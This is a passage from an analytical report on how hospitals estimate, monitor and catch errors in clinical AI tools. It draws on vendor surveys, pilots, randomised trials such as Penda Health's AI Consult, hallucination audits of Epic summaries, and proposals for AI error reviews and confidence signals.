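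Friedman still asks ChatGPT medical questions, but he now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts. This is a good way to catch invented sources, and it will also catch some real ones that the chatbot has misdescribed. It is much less likely to reveal a relevant study that the answer leaves out. He started checking after a colleague found a hallucination, which is one of the easiest errors to prove once someone looks.

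Time pressure discourages such checks. Samir Abboud, the head of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told the newspaper that he could dictate an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds. When AI drafts the report, he reviews and edits the draft in about 45 seconds. Roughly 30 seconds of extra checking would eliminate the time saved. His account doesn't suggest that he checks too little, but a hospital that bought the tool for speed would not want him to check much more.

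Many clinicians also have little help in deciding how much to check. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) says that 75% of clinicians lack guidance on AI in medical records made by Epic, a large US supplier. The figure comes from KLAS Research, a company that surveys users of health technology. Keith Morse, a paediatrician and informatics leader at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, told 24x7 Magazine that it would be "massively risky" to spread LLMs through a health system without training and support. His hospital has run an internal chatbot for more than a year, and he thinks careful planning can reduce the risks.

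### What executives have to judge

CommonSpirit Health, which runs more than 150 US hospitals, had about 250 active AI tools in its 2026 financial year, up from about 60 in 2023, an average increase of more than one tool a week. The figures come from a talk by its chief information officer, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *CommonSpirit CIO Daniel Barchi*. Estimating the risk of using the clinical tools would require measuring each one's error pattern on CommonSpirit's patients and the share of errors that staff catch.

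Few organisations could do that much testing. An audit of shared errors with 1,000 cases per tool would require 250,000 cases with known answers, though many of the tools are probably administrative and would not need auditing. Barchi doubts that more tools are better. CommonSpirit now prefers AI inside the software platforms it already uses, because it finds such tools easier to govern and teach. This may leave executives with fewer products to examine, but an error in a platform could affect every hospital that uses it.

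The hospital group also builds small tools itself. Barchi described asking a team for a tool to shorten hospital stays, which the team offered to deliver in three weeks. He expects such a tool to need revision after 18 to 24 months, which leaves limited time to learn its error pattern from experience.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at the Chicago health system Rush, says clinicians normally expect software to give the same result every time for the same input. AI does not work that way, he says, and its failures tend to be gradual. In TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*, Michael Attilio of Rome Health in New York state describes a similar expectation from a doctor, who told him he just wanted AI to work like his Tesla and his iPhone. Attilio was speaking on a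 panel hosted by Heidi, which makes his hospital's AI tool.

A doctor with this belief will tend to treat one good answer as proof that the tool can handle similar cases. That inference is sound for most software but not for an LLM that changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

Gautney wants the people who work with the system to stay alert "all the time" and report when something goes wrong. These reports are sensible as one source of information, because front-line staff see failures that no executive would. But using them as the main safeguard assumes that clinicians notice most errors, which the experiments contradict. Staff can report only the errors they notice, so a low number of reports might mean that the tool works well or that its errors are hard to see. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, shares AHRQ's concern that authoritative-sounding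 output leads users to over-rely on LLMs.

### Vendor figures and local tests

The most direct recent evidence on how US health systems test AI comes from interviews with 27 leaders in May and June 2026. The Center for Connected Medicine, part of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC, conducted them with KLAS Research. The results below are from TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*.

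| | Share |
|---|---|
| Organisations that had deployed AI from outside vendors | 93% |
| Of those, organisations that had evaluated the tools | 92% |
| Leaders who reported a dedicated data platform or environment for testing | 44% |
| Leaders who described their AI strategy as still developing | 63% |

The leaders meant different things by "validation," so the 92% is less reassuring than it looks. Some meant making sure that a tool worked within the daily routine, while others meant assessing accuracy, bias, clinical safety and drift (a gradual change in performance over time). Their methods ranged from formal vendor protocols to small pilots. A hospital could truthfully say it had validated an LLM after checking that its answers appeared in the right window and that doctors liked using it. The interviews therefore do not show how many of these organisations knew their tools' error rate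 on their own patients, let alone the pattern of errors.

A dedicated testing environment lets a hospital run a model on past cases without affecting current patients. Hospitals without one can still test a model but may have trouble measuring its accuracy. Most of the leaders said their organisations tested AI with analytics tools from a vendor or from the supplier of their record system. That supplier may also sell the AI, in which case the hospital depends on the same company for the product and for the tools to find its faults.

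The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 27 leaders. If the leaders had been a random sample, the 44% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 63%. The sample was probably not random, since leaders who agree to talk about AI testing may do more of it than others. UPMC (2026) describes "significant gaps" in validation and testing environments. HIT Consultant (2026) goes further and presents the results as evidence that the industry is buying AI far faster than it can validate it. The interviews make this plausible but are too few to establish it.

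Larger surveys mostly measure adoption. The American Hospital Association's *4 Health Systems Transforming Care with AI* (2026) reports that the share of US hospitals using predictive AI in their medical records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Those figures don't show how many of the hospitals had checked their models for accuracy or bias on local patients.

### Pilots and the experience of other hospitals

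Hospitals often try a tool with some of their staff before buying it for everyone. MultiCare, a health system in Washington state, compared three note-writing tools in a trial with about 550 physicians and other clinicians. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*, the team measured time spent in the medical record, after-hours work, productivity and billing codes. The share of clinicians with at least one symptom of burnout was 60% before the trial and 16% afterwards among those using a tool. The second figure excludes anyone who gave up on the tools, so the true improvement may be smaller.

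None of those measures is an error rate. A tool could save a clinician an hour a day and still record a lung examination that never took place. The trial was large enough to measure errors with little extra work. If each clinician had compared one draft note a week with a recording of the visit, MultiCare would have had about 550 checked notes a week, or about 180 per tool. If 5% of notes contained errors, these checks would have found about nine faulty notes per tool in the first week and about 90 in ten weeks, enough to begin sorting them by type of visit. The clinicians would have needed the recordings because they might not remember what a note had left out.

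MultiCare's chief medical information officer, Michael Han, named AI oversight as a top priority for 2026 and wants a single display that tracks bias, safety, drift and financial return across all tools. The leaders interviewed by the Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS had priorities similar to the trial's. They most often judged AI's value by efficiency and productivity, then by financial return, then by clinical outcomes.

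Other hospitals choose measures closer to patients' health. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, Sam Ash, chief information officer at South Shore Health in Massachusetts, says his hospital must define success before it tests an AI tool. For a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the hospital might look for changes in transfers to intensive care or emergency calls to the ward.

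These outcomes have an advantage over accuracy because they reflect both the errors that staff catch and the errors that the tool prevents. But they respond slowly and vary by chance. A hospital that transfers about 100 patients a month to intensive care would often see anything from 80 to 120 without any change in care. If a new tool prevented or caused ten transfers a month, the effect would be hard to detect in the first month. The total would also not show which patients the tool had failed.

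Ash, who still works in intensive care every week, brings clinicians into meetings with vendors so they can ask questions themselves. He says working with colleagues at other hospitals has helped most, since hospitals do not compete on AI. Peers can tell an executive which faults they have found, and this may be the easiest way to learn a tool's error pattern. If ten hospitals have each seen an LLM miss the same kind of headache, an eleventh can test for that error before buying the tool.

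Other facts about a tool are less likely to hold at another hospital. The same software may have a higher error rate at a hospital with older patients, and staff there may catch fewer errors because they are busier or less experienced. Hospitals may also be more willing to talk about successes than failures. An executive should ask peers for a list of the tool's errors and treat their overall satisfaction as weaker evidence.

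### Surveys from a company that sells AI

Several surveys have asked executives which AI errors worry them, but some come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. One such company is Carta Healthcare, which sells a service that uses AI and clinicians to extract data from medical records. Its press release *81% of Health System IT Leaders Say Clinicians Must Stay in Control* (2026) reports a survey of members of a professional association for hospital technology executives. Respondents named hallucinations as the top risk of AI without oversight, ahead of bias, drift, liability and the exposure of patient data. The press release omits the number of respondents.

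In the same survey, 77% of respondents said they had seen better outcomes when AI worked alongside clinicians than when it worked alone. This is also Carta's sales argument. It is weak evidence that the combination is more accurate, because hospitals rarely run clinical AI without people and few executives can have seen a fair comparison. Experiments comparing the two have found that when the AI is better than the people, adding people often makes the results worse.

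Another survey, also released by Carta, found a different top risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports that 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpretation of data as the main danger of AI without human oversight, and 75% said they rely on people to validate its output. All the percentages in the article are multiples of 12.5, and the smallest sample that could produce them is eight people. The actual sample may have been larger, but the results can't be taken as the opinion of the industry.

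The two surveys' results may differ because respondents chose from different options. "Hallucination" and "misinterpretation" also overlap, since an AI that misreads a blood test may then state a false diagnosis as fact. Omissions appear in neither survey's reported ranking, though they made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Executives may not worry much about omissions, or Carta may not have asked about them. Either way, a hospital that fears hallucination can end up testing for false statements and overlooking missing treatments.

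Carta's results are more informative where they do not obviously serve its interests. In Carta Healthcare's *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale* (2026), 26% of organisations had no clear owner for AI strategy. More leaders named difficulty connecting AI to the medical record as an obstacle to adoption (44%) than named clinicians' trust (26%). When asked what would speed up adoption, 36% chose case studies from peers with measured outcomes, and 28% wanted vendors to accept some of the risk if a product performed badly.

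Making a vendor pay when its error rate exceeds 3% could make its quoted figures more reliable, because it would have a reason to quote a rate it can meet. The contract would have to specify whose patients count and who decides what an error is, so the hospital would still need a way to measure errors.

### Which errors stop a deployment

Executives seem to judge AI tools mainly by what could happen if they fail. TechTarget's *KLAS: Ambient speech remains healthcare's top AI use case* describes a survey of 3,370 people at 1,742 healthcare organisations that found AI use concentrated in work KLAS considered low-risk. Seventy-nine percent of the organisations used software that turns a conversation into a note. Decision support, which includes advice on diagnosis and treatment, was far less common. Only one organisation reported actively using agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as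 giving answers. The survey dates from 2025, and some hospitals have since expanded their use of AI.

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta uses chatbots to contact patients after they leave hospital and remind them to collect their medicines. Emory lets departments make many of their own decisions about AI but requires extra review for some uses. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory's AI chief ready for agents*, Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer, says the triggers for this review include AI that deals with patients on its own, agentic behaviour, conflicts of interest and unauthorised use.

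Several of these triggers concern who can stop an error before it reaches a patient. This is practical because an executive who doesn't know a tool's error rate can still see whether it acts on its own. Gautney similarly says that patient-facing tools that keep learning need much more monitoring than models that follow a fixed procedure.

The approach can also give too much credit to human review. Suppose a reminder chatbot errs in 2% of 10,000 messages, nobody catches the errors, and each counts as 1 unit of harm, for a total of 200. An advice tool for doctors also errs in 2% of 10,000 answers, but the doctors catch 40% of the errors and each of the rest counts as 10 units, for a total of 1,200. The advice tool does six times as much harm in this example, but it might not get the extra review that the chatbot would get for acting alone.

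Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Boston, has a broader test. Rebecca Mishuris told MedCity News (2026) that any AI must have a clear positive effect without compromising safe care, privacy or data security. The safety part of this test can be hard to apply. For example, the health system's researchers have built an AI agent that summarises decades of a new patient's records before a visit. A doctor who reads the summary because she has no time for the full record can't tell whether it has left out an old allergy. To find out, the hospital would need people with enough time to read some of the full records and compare them with the summaries.

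Jane Moran, chief information and digital officer at Mass General Brigham, described a careful approach to AI in an interview, *Mass General Brigham's strategy is 'enabled by AI'* (Southwick, 2026). *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) includes her among the technology leaders who still rule out some uses of AI.

Hospitals also drop tools for reasons unrelated to errors. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology leaders are abandoning tools that patients ignored or that new features from Epic made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and cameras at Renown that use AI to help prevent falls. A disappointing tool is easy to identify because nobody uses it, but an inaccurate one can stay popular if it saves time. Sudipto Srivastava, who leads data and analytics at Montefiore in New York, says that healthcare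 organisations are good at adding technology and bad at removing it.

*Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that many clinical leaders, including chief medical officers, chief nursing officers and their colleagues in medical informatics, think their organisations are buying AI too hastily and without enough strategic discipline. *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (Dyrda, 2026) describes recurring failures of strategy that clinical leaders say endanger both patients and financial returns. These leaders are criticising how hospitals choose and manage AI, and they may see more of the consequences than the people who sign the contracts.

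Montefiore changed its process after a disagreement of this kind. It had first given decisions to a small group that could act fast, but people concerned with clinical care and people concerned with financial return reached different conclusions, so it brought them together in the same meetings. Meeting together makes it harder to approve a tool only because it saves time, but it doesn't show how often the tool makes errors.

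Clinicians may use AI tools that their hospital has not approved. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, told the AMA that governance committees can help prevent this "shadow AI". Emory has responded to demand from staff by giving them access to leading LLMs in a secure environment. If an executive bans an LLM because of its errors, doctors may use another one on their phones, where the hospital cannot record the mistakes.

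### Whether executives estimate errors well

These surveys and interviews show that executives worry about hallucination, depend heavily on human review and often measure time savings. None of them compared an executive's estimate of a tool's errors with the errors it actually made, so they don't show whether an executive who expects a 3% error rate is close to the truth or wrong by a factor of five.

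A hospital could test this when it buys its next tools. Before each local trial, each executive would write down a range that they are 90% sure contains the tool's error rate, the patients they think it will fail on, and the share of errors they think staff will catch. Over 20 tools, about 18 of an executive's ranges should contain the error rate the hospital measured. If only ten did, the executive would be overconfident, and the hospital would have good reason to demand more testing before approving the next purchase.

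## Records from AI tools in use

An executive can check an estimate of a tool's error rate only if someone later counts the tool's errors on the hospital's own patients. Records of live use can provide that count. Unlike vignettes, they can also show whether doctors open the tool at all, what they change in its drafts and how their patients fare. But they are harder to interpret than a benchmark because nobody has worked out the right answers beforehand.

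A sepsis alarm built by the medical records company Epic shows how long a weak tool can stay in use when nobody collects such records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in 2021. They compared the alarm's scores with what happened in about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, even though it went off in 18% of all stays. Its AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance), while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

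Staff could see that most alarms were false, since only about one in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. Missed cases were much harder to notice, because the alarm is silent both when a patient is well and when the software has failed to detect sepsis. Epic later revised the model, so these error rates don't describe the current product.

### Summaries that draw on little of the record

Bodanki and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a newer Epic product that uses generative AI to summarise a patient's notes inside the medical record, in a 2026 preprint. They collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital system, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

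Checking that many summaries by hand would take physicians a very long time, so the researchers built an AI detector that splits a summary into single statements and flags the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its output with physicians' judgments on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements.

The hallucination rate of about one in eight applies to statements, although the article's title might suggest that it applies to summaries. The average summary had about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about 7 of them. Unless the flagged statements were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries contained several.

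The detector also makes mistakes. It disagreed with the physicians on about 9 of the 295 statements in the five test summaries, or 3%. If it made mistakes at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be between about 9%, if they were all false alarms, and about 15%, if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger gap between the measured and true rates. The hallucination rate also gives every statement the same weight, so a wrong admission date counts as much as an invented allergy.

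The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Leaving out some of the others may be harmless, because hospital notes often repeat one another. But the detector checked only the statements in each summary, so the 12% doesn't count errors of omission.

The researchers also had the tool generate 385 summaries twice, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate, but a doctor who reads one doesn't know what the other would have contained.

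Nearly all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, while 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science attributes the others' caution to the tool's inconsistency, though a survey of this kind can't establish the reason. Their caution fits the measured error rate. The 45.9% would be relying on summaries with about seven flagged statements each. The survey measured how far clinicians trusted the tool overall, not whether they knew which statements to doubt.

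UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial in which 284 outpatient physicians either receive an Epic summary tool for 90 days or work as usual, before the health system introduces it everywhere. According to its official title, the trial is aimed at physicians' cognitive task load.

### What doctors correct in a draft and what they leave in

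A trial in a paediatric emergency department gives the most direct live evidence on whether doctors spot single errors. The errors were the model's own rather than planted. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from a standard template or an open-weight LLM drafted for a doctor to edit. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with an AI draft.

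Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports how the doctors dealt with two kinds of error.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

These numbers are small, and several errors may come from the same draft or doctor, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. A doctor may remember that a child did not have a symptom the draft mentions, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes. If she wrote "MS" for morphine sulphate and the draft gives "magnesium sulphate", she may misread it as "morphine sulphate" because she expects to see that.

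The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were checking carefully. But they left 20 of these 44 errors in the final records, about one for every three drafts. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the finished records, which would reveal the errors doctors overlook as well as the ones they change. A simple remedy in this department would be for the software to leave abbreviations alone or expand them from a fixed list, so that doctors would no longer have to catch errors they often miss.

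Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so by the rule of three, the true rate of serious discrepancies in AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place in a single department and did not track the children's long-term health.

Doctors may edit AI drafts less because the drafts are better or because they check them less closely. A pilot on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York supports the second explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, although the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

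Another pilot, published in *JAMA Network Open*, had more favourable results. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians used AI-written text in their final note after 57% of 384 discharges, and that missing details were the main concern. The pilot relied on physicians to report safety problems, so it would have missed any errors they overlooked. Hughes, a health technology reporter, quotes the researchers as saying that such tools may be safe with "appropriate guardrails". They also warned that vendors often put speed ahead of validation, and that hospitals might use the time saved to give clinicians more work. Doctors would then have less time to check the drafts.

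### When doctors stop opening the tool

An advice tool can prevent errors only if doctors consult it, and benchmarks don't test whether they do. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department. One of two parallel units had SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several LLMs, and the other worked as usual.

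Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from the tool clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Use also fell during each shift, and the odds that a physician would open the tool dropped by 28% with each additional hour on duty (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

With this fall in odds, a physician with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later and a 10% chance after eight hours. If doctors make more mistakes late in a shift, they would be least likely to open the tool when they most need its help.

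Yesil attributes the drop in use to exhaustion, but the study doesn't establish that. Doctors might open the tool less often toward the end of a shift because the department is busier then, or because they already have plans for most of their patients. Fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain why use fell from one week to the next, unless the shifts became longer. Fading novelty is at least as likely an explanation.

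The physicians kept using the tool for some tasks. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. They may have learned where it helped most, or found it convenient for writing requests. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, so the tool had no visible effect on how fast they moved through the department. The study was too short and too small to show whether the tool prevented rare mistakes.

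### A safety check that runs by itself

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had a similar problem with the first version of its tool, AI Consult. Clinicians had to click a button to get an LLM's comments on a visit. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician moves on from a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads what she has written so far and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks a moderate concern that she may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing.

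Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the rule more lenient to keep clinicians from starting to ignore the warnings.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares 39,849 visits in 2025 to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians checked the visit notes for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The physicians must therefore have found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits without the tool and treatment errors in about half, so a clinic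 that starts with fewer errors has less to gain.

However, the raters judged only the notes and never saw the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write down more will make their notes look better even if the care stays the same. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

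In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most of the primary care in these clinics, to work with or without the tool. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

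Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment mattered because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. Because the estimate changed direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

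The trial can still rule out a large effect, since its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. It assigned the tool to clinicians at random, and a panel of family physicians rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate, which is good evidence that AI Consult improved the notes. The trial cannot show whether the tool prevents or causes rare disasters. A study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

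The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Only 82 of the warnings were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice. Most were probably cases of disuse, in which clinicians did not follow advice they should have taken. The laboratory experiments deliberately included wrong advice and mostly tested for the opposite mistake, following advice that should be rejected. Because only 42 warnings were unsafe, the review is poor evidence of how often clinicians accept harmful advice. It also leaves out every visit in which the tool showed green or yellow but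 should have shown red.

The comparison may understate the benefit because the two groups of clinicians worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. Clinicians without the tool may also have learned from the earlier version, which Penda had introduced in February 2024.

### Why incident reports undercount AI errors

Few hospitals can run a trial for every tool, and most rely on staff to report what goes wrong. These reports will miss most AI errors, partly because nobody notices the errors. Researchers found the wrong abbreviations in the paediatric discharge records only by comparing the drafts with the final versions.

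Error reports can also misrepresent how common each type of error is. That department had 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrong abbreviations. If the doctors had reported every error they corrected, the log would have contained 18 additions and 6 wrong abbreviations. A safety officer reading it would have thought additions were three times as common, and might have focused the hospital's effort on the errors doctors already catch.

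Staff may also notice harm without connecting it to the AI. If a patient reacts to a drug because an AI summary left out his allergy, staff will probably report it as a prescribing error. The doctor may not remember reading the summary, and she has no reason to suspect it if everything in it was true. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, acknowledge that hospitals are more likely to identify an AI-related event when clinicians recognise that AI was involved.

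In an invented example, a hospital's AI tools make 1,000 errors a year. Staff notice and correct 300 of them but report only 5% of those, or 15. Another 20 errors go unnoticed at the time and lead to harm. Staff report the harm in all 20 cases but mention the AI in only 5. The hospital then has 20 reports of AI errors out of 1,000, and 15 of them are about errors that did no harm.

Even an error that someone notices and correctly attributes to the AI may be impossible to reconstruct. The vendor may have updated the model since, or the hospital may not have saved the prompt and the output. Rerunning the request is a poor substitute for a saved output, since fewer than two in five of the regenerated IP Insights summaries matched the original in meaning. If the model now gives a good answer, investigators can't tell whether an update fixed the fault or the model would still fail on another attempt.

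Pooling reports from many hospitals can reveal rare faults that a single hospital would take for bad luck. ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, announced one such effort in August 2026, opening its reporting network to AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

This kind of network can't measure error rates, because it has no data on how often each tool works correctly. Forty reports about one tool and ten about another could mean that the first is worse, that four times as many hospitals use it, or that its errors are easier to spot.

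### Reviewing one error from start to finish

Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals examine individual AI errors and near misses in detail, as surgeons do with complications. In a surgical morbidity and mortality conference, colleagues reconstruct a case without assigning blame, ask what contributed to the outcome and agree on changes. A similar conference for AI has to preserve more evidence, since the software may change and the outcome may depend on the exact prompt, the display and the user.

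In an invented case, the doctor accepts the LLM's reply and sends the man with the headache home with painkillers. Nine days later the man briefly loses the sight in one eye. A hospital eye clinic diagnoses giant cell arteritis, starts steroids and saves his vision.

The review begins when somebody detects the error. In this case the eye clinic writes to the doctor, who remembers asking the LLM and reports the error. She fills in a standard form with the patient's history, what she typed, what the LLM replied and what a safe reply would have contained (urgent steroids and a referral). She also records what harm occurred or could have occurred and how the problem was found, but she doesn't have to explain why the software failed.

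Technical staff next save the evidence, including the prompt, the reply, the model version and a screenshot of what she saw. They find that the vendor updated the model five days after the visit. Given the same prompt, the new version puts arteritis first. Without the saved reply, the hospital might have concluded that she had misread it.

A group with clinical, technical and patient safety expertise then meets to trace how the error reached the patient. The group considers the software, the user, the display and the hospital's rules together, which Mui and colleagues call "tool-in-loop attribution". It finds that the LLM left out urgent treatment, that nothing on the screen warned of this, and that the doctor had another patient waiting. It sorts these findings under four headings.

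| Heading | Meaning | In the headache case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | New headache in an older patient with only slight inflammation in the blood |
| Mechanism | How the AI or its use created risk | The LLM took the blood test as reassuring and omitted steroids |
| Clinical pathway | How care changed | Nine days' delay in treatment, with a risk of blindness |
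| Corrective action | What the hospital will do | A fixed rule that asks about arteritis whenever an older patient has a new headache and a tender scalp |

Finally, the group makes someone responsible for the corrective action, sets a deadline, and later checks that the action worked. The head of primary care might have three months to introduce the rule. She could also have staff search the LLM's logs for similar patients. If the LLM had left out urgent treatment in 6 of 30 such cases, the hospital would know about a weakness that a single doctor might need years to discover. If it had done so only once, the group might choose a smaller change.

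If the doctor had used an unapproved chatbot on her phone, the hospital would probably have no logs to search. Mui and colleagues would still review the case and treat the missing records and lack of approval as failures of the hospital's controls.

There is little evidence for the method so far. Mui and colleagues applied it to five illustrative cases they produced with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, the model recommended refilling methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients should take once a week, at the daily dose printed on the patient's pill bottle. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped write the proposal, and each case had a clear textbook answer. No hospital has yet shown that the reviews make errors less likely to recur.

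The reviews also depend on someone noticing an error. A hospital could reduce this weakness by checking a random sample of AI outputs and reviewing the errors found there along with those that staff report. If staff compared 100 AI drafts a month with the records they were based on, and errors were as frequent as in the paediatric trial, they would find about 38 wrong abbreviations, and doctors would have left roughly 28 of them in the final record.

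## Trials of ways to show clinicians when to doubt an AI

Audits of this kind find errors after the doctor has signed the record. To prevent harm, she needs a reason to doubt an answer in time to act on that doubt. She will rarely get one from experience, because she hears about too few of the tool's errors. Researchers have tried other ways to give her one, from putting a warning light beside the answer to withholding the answer.

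### Accuracy figures and confidence signals

The simplest method is to tell clinicians how accurate a tool is, which gives them only its error rate. A more ambitious method is to show a confidence signal, which changes from case to case. It shows which answers are more likely to be wrong, which is part of the error pattern. This gives the doctor a reason to look for an error in a particular answer, but she still has to find it herself.

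A confidence signal should be calibrated, but a calibrated signal can still be useless. Suppose three tools each answer the same ten questions and get six right.

| Tool | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% on five answers, 40% on the other five | 4 of the first five, 2 of the other five | Yes |
| Second | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Third | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | No |

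A doctor who uses the first tool can find three of the four errors by checking only the five low-confidence answers. The second tool's signal is just as well calibrated, but it gives the same error rate for all ten answers, so she can't tell which ones to check. The third tool's signal would lead her to expect one error when there are four.

Ten cases can illustrate calibration but are too few to test it. Even if answers rated 80% each have an 80% chance of being right, a set of five will all be right about a third of the time. A hospital would need several hundred answers with that rating to tell whether they are right 80% of the time or only 75%.

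In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues, who had run the earlier trial with planted errors in Pakistan, posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of both methods together. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the case at hand, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the mean of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

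Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, errors in half of the recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the cues might recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models.

The trial's protocol focuses on the vignettes with wrong advice, where a warning ought to help most. But the 7.6-point gain does not separate the cues' effect on the use of wrong advice from their effect on the use of right advice, and a hospital would need to know both. If the figure is an average over all six vignettes and the cues made no difference where the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was wrong. If they also led physicians to reject some good advice, lowering scores there by 5 points,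 the gain on wrong advice must have been about 20 points. With a tool that is wrong in 3% of cases, the cues would raise the average score by about half a point in the first scenario and lower it by about 4 points in the second. The loss might be smaller in practice, since a tool with fewer errors should also show fewer red lights.

The planted errors probably also made the raters' task easier. The three LLMs may readily detect a mistake a researcher inserted into another model's answer, especially one that none of them would make. They are less likely to detect a mistake they would make themselves, and different models make some of the same mistakes.

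The trial also can't show which cue helped, though the traffic light was probably the more helpful. The benchmark figure described ChatGPT's usual performance, but the researchers had altered half of the recommendations, so physicians who took the figure at face value had no reason to expect that many errors.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A signal that draws doctors' attention to some answers takes it away from others. In an invented example, an LLM gives 1,000 answers and marks 900 green, of which 97% are right, and 100 red, of which half are right. The signal is well calibrated if green means a 97% chance of being right and red means a 50% chance. Without the signal, doctors catch 40% of all errors. With it, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green.

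| | Errors made | Errors that reach patients without the signal | Errors that reach patients with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green answers | 27 | 16 | 24 |
| Red answers | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| All answers | 77 | 46 | 34 |

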